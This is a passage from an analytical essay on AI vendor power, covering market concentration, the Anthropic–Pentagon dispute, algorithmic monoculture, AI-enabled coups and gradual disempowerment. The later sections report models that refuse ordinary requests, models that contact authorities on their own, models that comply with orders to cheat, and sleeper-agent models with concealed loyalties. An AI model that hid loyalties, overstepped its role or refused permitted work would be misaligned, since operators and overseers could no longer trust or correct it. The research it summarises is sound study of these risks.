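| Ramp, October 2026, customer relationships | Anthropic 47%, OpenAI 42%, SpaceXAI 7%, Google 5% | About 4,000 |

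The mid-2025 shares come from Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Ramp's percentages overlap because one business can pay several vendors, so the last row rescales them to add up to 100% before the formula is applied. Google's 4.5% in that row comes from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), which covers January. The row leaves out smaller vendors, so the true figure is probably lower.

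The index is above 1,800 in every row, so the market for models is highly concentrated whichever source is right. It is much less clear that concentration is increasing. Menlo's figures show no consistent trend, and they measure usage in one case and spending in another. In Ramp's data, an index for OpenAI and Anthropic alone fell from about 5,900 to 5,000 in a year because Anthropic caught up, and 5,000 is the lowest score two companies can have. The index also can't show that the leader changed. In Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share roughly halved between 2023 and 2025, which a customer would hardly have noticed from the index alone.

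Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share of AI start-up revenues, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. That figure excludes Google, which isn't a start-up but is one of their main rivals.

### Why only a few suppliers might survive

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. If C is the cost of production and two companies would make quantities Q₁ and Q₂, this means:

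C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Large fixed costs can concentrate the supply of AI models. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer gains customers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that parts of the AI stack are already monopolies or oligopolies.

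A developer also needs enough computing power to serve its customers. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company that had reserved chips and data centres years earlier could have taken those customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how this advantage can grow, as more computing power leads to better models, more customers and then more money for computing.

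Experience with a model may also favour its existing supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds an application on one developer's model and learns to adapt it through use. The platform behind the shop's refund agent, for example, might learn over thousands of cases how its model misreads complaints. If that knowledge doesn't carry over to a rival's model, it adds to the platform's switching cost. Under some conditions, the developer charges a low fee at first to encourage this learning, so low prices today are weaker evidence of lasting competition than they appear.

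Bundling can protect a supplier even if its model is no better than its rivals'. If a shop's office software includes an AI agent at no visible extra charge, a separate agent is worth buying only if it is better enough than the bundled one to justify its full price. Cloud companies can do something similar by offering discounts to customers that already store their data with them.

### When a vendor competes with its own customers

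Some developers sell both access to a model and applications built on it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, competes with coding tools from companies that pay Anthropic for the same models. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when such a developer would gain by giving rivals worse service. Economists call this foreclosure, which means using control of something rivals need in order to weaken them in another market.

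In Besanson's model, one developer supplies several application companies and runs an application of its own. It first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each application gets. Quality covers speed, reliability, features and how much text the model can take in at once. The application companies see these terms and decide whether to take part. Those that do then invest in their products and set their prices, and customers choose among them. The quality that customers experience is:

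Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the model service, e is the application company's own effort, and α is the share of overall quality that comes from the service. Slower answers directly make a rival's product worse. They also give the rival less reason to improve it, because fewer customers would benefit.

By degrading the service, the developer wins customers from its rivals but loses access fees when some of them leave. The best gap for the developer between its own quality and theirs is:

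gap = (1/γ) × [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η ÷ q]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | How fast the cost of providing quality rises |
| m | The developer's margin on its own application |
| S, s | Market share of the developer's application, and of each rival's |
| p | What a rival pays for access |
| ρ | Probability that a rival takes part |
| η | How strongly taking part depends on service quality |
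| q | Quality that rivals receive |

The first term in the brackets is what the developer gains by favouring its own application, and the second is the access revenue it puts at risk. Suppose the developer's application has 40% of the market and each rival has 10%. With α at 0.6, γ at 0.3 and a margin of 1.67, the developer gives its own application a quality of 0.80. The most profitable quality to give rivals is about 0.51 if p × ρ × η is 0.1, and about 0.75 if it is 0.2. In both cases the developer gives rivals lower quality without having to raise its prices. These numbers are invented and hold market shares fixed, but they show that a developer treats rivals much better when it would lose more revenue by driving them away.

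In the model, rivals can see how good their service is before they commit, but real customers often can't tell deliberate slowness from slowness caused by heavy demand. A rival that doesn't notice poor service won't leave because of it, so η is small and the developer has more to gain from degrading the service. Outside tests of speed and model identity would therefore help companies that build on an AI model, as well as their customers' auditors.

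When price competition reduces what a developer earns from rivals' access fees, the developer loses less by driving those rivals away. Kharazian reports that the average price of a token fell 21% in one month, but businesses' total spending on tokens rose slightly at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals remain valuable customers as long as they buy enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices.

Besanson describes two other ways to disadvantage rivals. A company whose assistant chooses which application handles a request can steer work towards its own products. A developer can also give its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Besanson expects that kind of advantage to last longer, because competition among generally available models doesn't erode it. Developers may have good safety reasons for restricting a model that can break into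 computer networks, so it is hard for outsiders to tell caution from favouritism.

Besanson's model is a theory of incentives, and he doesn't present it as evidence that any company has degraded a rival's service. A rough comparison of four companies suggests that conditions for foreclosure are most favourable at Google and OpenAI, while Anthropic's risk is low for consumer products but higher for coding agents. These rankings rest partly on Besanson's judgement about the inputs. The model also includes only one AI developer, although customers in 2026 could choose among several. Besanson accepts that foreclosure matters less where software makes it easy to send work to another AI model.

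Common ownership can also benefit customers. Xu and colleagues find that when the developer and the application company merge, they stop charging each other a fee and invest more in adapting the model. The merger leaves everyone better off if experience with one model is valuable enough. Otherwise, customers can lose more from being tied to that model than they gain.

### The case against a natural monopoly

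Goldstein and Salib argue that whether supply concentrates depends on how large the fixed costs are relative to the market. They suggest that a model costing $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run could bring in over $10 billion. After running costs, that leaves roughly $5 billion, enough to pay for five such training runs if prices stayed the same. If training cost $4 billion, the same market would support only one. Competition would lower prices, so the market would support fewer companies than this, and training is only part of what developers spend on research. Still, the markets for railways and power grids were much less able to support a second company.

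Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. On that estimate alone, a company that matched the leader two years later would pay an eighth as much, but a company only three months behind would still pay about three quarters. A close follower therefore needs other savings, which Goldstein and Salib say it can get by accepting a slightly weaker model. Large increases in computing power bring fairly small gains in ability, so a slightly weaker model can cost far less to train. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, while GPT-4, an older and weaker model, cost OpenAI over $100 million. The DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's does too.

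They argue that a company with many users gains little from their conversations, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. For agents, this is the weakest part of their argument. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. An agent that handles refunds can also find out whether a customer disputed the decision, which is feedback that no conversation provides.

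Customers also prefer different models for different jobs, which Goldstein and Salib see as another obstacle to monopoly. They are right, but this preference can also make customers more dependent on their suppliers. If only one model handles a company's code well, the company can't credibly threaten to switch to a cheaper model that is good at writing letters.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib suggest that a little market power may be useful, because companies spend more on research when they expect to profit from a lead for a while. Prices have fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 in early 2025 and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 that August. But they deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis. They may be right that several developers will survive, but that does not answer Besanson's concern about what each developer does to the companies that build on its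 model.

### How closely open-weight models follow

If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good as the best, closed developers can't charge much more for theirs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

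How far open-weight models lag depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be closer to what customers would notice.

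For refunds, a gap of a few months between models hardly matters, because a model that could handle them in September can still do so in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and other companies can now host it too. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects much of this work to suit cheaper models.

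So far, though, most spending goes to the leaders' top models, which took 69.5% in October, slightly more than in September. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify, and a lead of a few months may be worth paying for in difficult programming. Open-weight models therefore probably limit prices more for routine work than for the hardest tasks.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. Models already released remain available, but open-weight models will fall behind the leaders unless someone keeps paying to train new ones.

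### What it means to use several suppliers

Many of Ramp's business customers pay both leading AI vendors. In October 2026, 56.8% of its customers paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% therefore paid both, which is at least half of those that paid for AI. The same calculation for October 2025 gives a minimum of 5.3%. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), a Fortune commentary, puts the share of enterprises running three or more model families at 81%, up from 68%, but Messer has his own AI ventures to promote.

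This is good evidence that no vendor has shut the others out, but weaker evidence that customers can get better terms by threatening to switch vendors. A retailer that uses Claude for software and ChatGPT for marketing has two suppliers but no alternative for either job. A more useful figure would be the share of work that customers move when one vendor raises its price or gets worse.

Suppliers can also fail together. Suppose the retailer has two vendors, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each vendor's outages come from a cloud provider they share, that rises to about 44 hours. Marciniak points out more generally that apparently competing models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or sales platform. Hopkins and colleagues add that AI supply chains often lack the spare capacity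 and separation between parts that would let a company isolate a failure.

These connections are hard for a customer to see. KubeDojo's *Chapter 67* recounts how Anthropic chose Google's cloud in early 2023, then made Amazon its main cloud provider later that year and its main training partner in 2024. A shop that keeps Google's Gemini as a backup for Claude has models from two developers, but some Claude requests may run on Google's computers. The shop would have to ask its vendor where its own requests run. Even two separate cloud providers may have to wait for chips from the same manufacturer when they need to expand.

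### What competition authorities have done

The UK has gone furthest towards a decision that would affect how businesses buy AI. In October 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the authority set rules for the company's conduct (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The proposal covers products that more than a million UK organisations use, and the possible rules concern bundles, compatibility and customer choice (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026). The authority is concerned that Microsoft makes it too hard for customers to switch (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026).

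The proposal deals with bundling, in which a company's strength in office software helps it sell an AI assistant. It isn't a finding that the market for AI models is concentrated. The authority published responses to its consultation on 2 December and expects to decide in 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists AI features and cloud licensing among the subjects the authority may look at next.

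According to Marciniak, the European Commission identified access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power in its 2024 analysis of generative AI. Besanson reports that both the Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission have named vertical integration and companies favouring their own products as key risks. Identifying these risks does not prove that a company has harmed competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that regulators have investigated for several years without showing lasting market power or harm to customers.

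That argument somewhat weakens the claim that one company already controls the market for models. It is less effective against Besanson's concern, because an authority that looks for rising prices would miss a developer that kept its prices low but gave rivals slower service. To detect this, the authority would need the developer's records of how it treats its own application and other companies' applications.

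## How control of the stack becomes power over decisions

A vendor can influence its customers' decisions, such as which refunds they pay, only if it can cut off their access, shape how the model behaves, or exploit what it learns about their business. Market dominance alone does not give it that influence. Executives in organisations that deploy agents can also gain control, because they need fewer people's agreement once agents do the work.

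### Cutting customers off

If a vendor hosts the model and closes a customer's account, every agent that relies on the account stops at its next request. The vendor can also agree to keep the account open only if the customer avoids certain uses. Either threat works best when the customer has more to lose from a closure than the vendor. The kitchen shop's fees are trivial to a large vendor, but the shop might need weeks to get refunds running elsewhere.

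AI companies have cut off competitors' access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's paid direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes coding tools, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service.

Whole countries can lose access too. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere with controlling owners in China or other excluded countries. Sometimes a government's action prompts the cutoff. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, although India had imposed none. Nayara went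 to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Those services weren't AI agents, but a company that ran its refunds or payroll on a hosted model would be exposed in the same way.

The threat is weaker if the customer has a substitute. Chinese firms can use domestic models, the best of which are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using that version whatever the developer decides.

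### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented fight over conditions of use is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable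 enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

By January 2026 both sides were arguing their case in public. The following month, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that tensions had reached a crisis point over the use of Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a software company. A senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the raid. The court describes what appears to be the same exchange, and adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

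On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating it as essential to that security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

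Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it a risk under two different laws. It won in California. A preliminary ruling on 26 March blocked the measures, and within about a week the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In its final ruling on 27 August, the court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

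On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the other supply chain risk designation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and bar the use of Claude in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) thought it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

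The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved by 10 September, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude altogether. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report, says the department had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was built into several systems.

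### How much power each side had

The Pentagon's official justification was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this, showing that once Anthropic has delivered a model for the military's systems, it cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The California court called the usage limits "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's power came from its right to refuse a new contract and its control over how it trains the next model. The kitchen shop is more exposed, because its vendor runs the model and can stop or change it at any time.

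The judges in Washington were worried about training. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the contract allowed. The government and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and the California court complained that nobody had explained why such tests wouldn't catch sabotage. But testing can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so the fear has some basis. It applies equally to every other vendor's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than they are.

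The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about who should decide. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government in Washington, objects to companies becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to seek an exception. That arrangement would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

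Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in Washington that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whether that answers AFPI depends on how easily the customer can leave. A vendor's condition is one more term of sale if the customer can change vendors, but works like a veto if it can't. The Pentagon needed about seven months to leave, and Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

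It is hard to tell how much disruption the move caused. Palantir's technology chief said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir runs Maven, the military platform on which much of the work took place, so it has a reason to make the switch sound easy. Michael, who said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models, has a similar reason. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to those systems' lack of agents and software connections, not to the loss of Claude.

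The government could hurt Anthropic in far more ways than Anthropic could hurt it. It could order every agency to stop buying, frighten off private customers that also did military work, and threaten to compel supply. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But the government still wanted Anthropic's best product. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports cited in the California ruling said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

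So conditions on access gave this vendor some bargaining power, but not enough to prevail over a customer with money, lawyers and several rival suppliers to choose from. The kitchen shop has none of these. The case also shows how governments could gain power over other organisations. If a government can force a vendor to change what its model will do, the change may reach every business that uses the model.

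### One model's defaults in many organisations

A vendor can affect its customers' decisions without threatening anybody, because its model has tendencies from training, such as how readily it accepts a complaint or how much weight it gives to an unbroken career. Deployers can override these with instructions, but few will write one for a tendency they haven't noticed.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The California court found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its other suppliers to fix the problem. Refusals are easy to notice, and a federal agency can get a vendor's attention, but a slight bias in how a model ranks job applicants is much harder to see.

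Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer screens them with a model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants.

| Screening | Wrong rejections, out of 10,000 applications | Qualified people rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
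| Ten independent models | 2,000 | Almost certainly none |
| Ten models that share half their mistakes | 2,000 | About 100 |
| One shared model | 2,000 | 200 |
| One shared model that wrongly rejects only 5% | 500 | 50 |

With independent models, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With one shared model, it is 20%, because each employer repeats the same mistake. In the second row, 10% of applicants have some feature that leads every model to reject them, and each model independently rejects about 11% of the rest. An auditor who examined any one employer would find the same 20% error rate in each of the first three rows, so audits of individual deployers can't detect whether the same people are being rejected everywhere.

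The last row is the best argument for sharing a model. The shared model there is much more accurate and makes a quarter as many mistakes, though they still fall on the same 50 people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a more accurate model can also hurt employers. If two firms hire in turn from one ranking, the second firm inherits the ranking's mistakes, whereas a separate ranking might correct some of them. The two firms together can therefore hire worse people than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

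Real models fall somewhere between independent and identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that err at random would agree a third of the time on questions with three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Ten employers with ten different vendors may therefore be closer to the table's second row than to its first.

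An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. All the available systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and improving one system rarely helped with those cases.

These two studies measure errors on tests, not how many people real employers have shut out. A lawsuit in California may provide some evidence of that. Derek Mobley says that employers using screening software from one company, Workday, turned down more than 100 of his applications. In May 2025 a judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his claim of age discrimination. Workday denies the claim, and the ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates.

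Purchasing may be affected in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that each model has its own stable preferences among equivalent tools. If thousands of businesses let one model choose their suppliers, a small preference could decide which suppliers survive. Lenders that use the same model might all refuse the same borrower.

A shared default that nobody chose becomes a source of power once a vendor can change it deliberately and customers either won't notice or can't override it. Deployers can limit this power at little expense. An employer could send a random 5% of rejected applications to a person for review, and a shop could do the same with refused refunds. Both would then have a chance of noticing a change in the model's behaviour, though they might still attribute it to the applicants or the products.

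### What vendors learn about their customers

The company that owns the platform behind the shop's refund agent can see which brands of kettle break, how much the shop loses on each and which customers complain most. If that company also sold kitchenware, it would know which products to stock. A company that builds accounting software on a rented model has a similar worry, because the model's developer might learn how the software works and build a competing product.

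Contracts rule out part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. But that promise doesn't necessarily cover other uses of the data, such as studying which tasks customers automate. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of September 2025, for example, analysed about a million records of business customers' use of its models. In 77% of them, the customer had handed over a task rather than worked on it with Claude. Anthropic grouped the records with automated tools so that its researchers didn't read individual ones. The research shows that a vendor can find out what its customers use agents for, which would help it decide what product to sell next. It doesn't show that Anthropic has used the information in that way.

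Online retail offers a closer example of the alleged harm. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business compete with them. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a legally binding promise not to use the data, and the case ended without a finding that it had broken the law. The case still suggests that a company that both runs a platform and competes on it will be tempted to use its competitors' data against them.

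How much a vendor can learn about the use of its model depends on where the model runs. The military version of Claude scored users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. If the official quoted by Axios is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in Venezuela. Palantir, which ran the platform, was in a better position to know. Deployers who worry about the model's developer should also ask what the platform company records.

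Vendors have a strong commercial reason to keep their promises, since businesses would stop sending confidential material to a vendor caught breaking them. But a customer would find it hard to detect a broken promise. If the platform's owner began selling a sturdier kettle, the shop couldn't tell whether the idea came from its complaints or from ordinary market research.

### Executives who need fewer people

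Agents can also shift power within the organisation that uses them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most extreme version of this argument, examining how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Anyone who tries to take power illegitimately needs help from soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems do that work and obey whoever controls them, the group no longer needs these people's cooperation. The danger is greater if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

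A mild version could happen at the kitchen shop. Suppose the manager decides to refuse every claim under $30, including valid ones. With forty clerks, the manager has to tell all of them. If each has a 5% chance of reporting this to someone outside, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With an agent and three members of staff, it falls to about 14%. Clerks influence one another, so their choices wouldn't be independent, but a report would still be less likely with fewer people.

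Employees have used this power. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven platform, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Whether or not the employees were right, neither the protest nor the threat would have counted for much if agents could have done their work. In the Horizon case, a former Fujitsu engineer was largely responsible for revealing that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely.

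Some experimental evidence suggests that agents object less than people do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025) asked people and language models to carry out tasks for somebody who could profit from cheating. When told to cheat outright, the models were much more likely than the people to comply. The people giving instructions also cheated more when they could set a vague goal for the machine instead of spelling out the lie. The tasks were small games for small sums, and developers have since released newer models, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to an order to commit a serious crime.

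MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also warn that whoever controls highly advanced AI could seize power, a separate danger from the AI itself escaping control. They propose that many parties keep access to the most advanced models, and that democratic countries share out data centres and the supply of chips. Both papers are about systems that could replace most of a government's or company's staff. Most organisations are far from this, and nearly all the firms in the Bank of England's survey still limited what their agents could do alone.

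### Models with concealed loyalties

Davidson and colleagues also worry about models that secretly serve someone other than the organisation using them. A senior executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign government might arrange this during training. The model would behave normally in nearly all its work and favour that person or government only when it mattered. Every organisation that used the model would be relying on agents that secretly served someone else, even if its own leaders were honest.

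In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only in particular circumstances, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging test, in which four teams examined a model without knowing its hidden aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves in both experiments, so neither is evidence that any vendor has done this, but if somebody did, the kitchen shop would be unlikely to find out by itself.

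### Boards, courts, rivals and models that refuse

Organisations that use agents still have some defences against leaders who abuse their position. For example, a board can dismiss a chief executive. But directors depend on others for information, and may hear less if few staff remain to tell them. Agents could make up for some of this because their instructions would be logged, whereas a manager could tell clerks in conversation to refuse valid claims. The log helps only if the manager can't edit it.

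Courts can compel disclosure and reverse decisions. The California ruling restored Anthropic's products to civilian agencies within weeks, but the judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. A court also needs somebody to bring a case, and evidence to support it.

Competition protects people who can go elsewhere. A shop that refuses valid refunds will lose customers to one that pays them, and a vendor whose models turn out to have hidden loyalties would probably lose most of its business. Competition is little help to someone dealing with a tax office or an army, and it also fails if the rivals all use the same model.

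The most direct response is to train models to refuse illegitimate orders, as a conscientious employee would. One such model could protect people in thousands of organisations at once, including those whose staff would have kept quiet. Köbis and colleagues found that instructions against cheating reduced it, and that a specific ban worked better than general appeals to honesty. Refusing is also safer than reporting, because an agent that has misread the accounts could do great harm to an innocent company by reporting it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities or the press when researchers gave it evidence of serious fraud and told it to act boldly.

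Training models to refuse illegitimate orders also gives more power to whoever trains them, because the trainer decides which orders are illegitimate. A refund agent that won't reject a claim it considers valid protects the customer with the cracked kettle from a dishonest manager, but it also lets the vendor overrule an honest manager who has information the agent lacks, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The vendor's power is easier to accept if it publishes its rules in advance, applies them to every client and leaves ordinary business decisions alone, because the shop can then read the rules before it signs and choose another vendor if it disagrees.

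## Whether dependence on automated organisations could become irreversible

The most far-reaching worry about AI agents is that many organisations, each automating for sensible reasons, could together become dependent on agents in a way that none of them could reverse. The kitchen shop could give up its refund agent because experienced people and rival products would still be available, although it would have to hire clerks, find out what its 140 rules are for and put up with some bad months. If people across the whole economy had forgotten how to work without agents, organisations would have no experienced staff to hire.

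### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that tries to seize power. The steps are roughly these:

1. Governments, companies and markets serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army.
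2. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that need.
3. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. A company whose staff approve every decision loses business to one whose agents act alone, and countries face similar pressure from rival countries.
4. Once institutions don't need people, a strike threatens nobody, and people who earn no wages have less to spend. Institutions can then drift away from what people want without paying for it.
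5. Drift in one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion.
6. Eventually people have too little money and influence to reverse the process.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from history. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get their revenue from oil rather than taxes and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades.

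The second step is a forecast. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and most US firms that use AI still use it only to help people with existing tasks. The third step is plausible but has limits, because mistakes cost money, just as checking does. UK financial firms compete hard, yet nearly all restrict what their agents may do on their own.

The fifth step in the argument is that the obvious remedies might not work. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on the government for their living. The government would no longer depend on their work or taxes, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

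People might also lose influence before agents replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

### How dependence could feed itself

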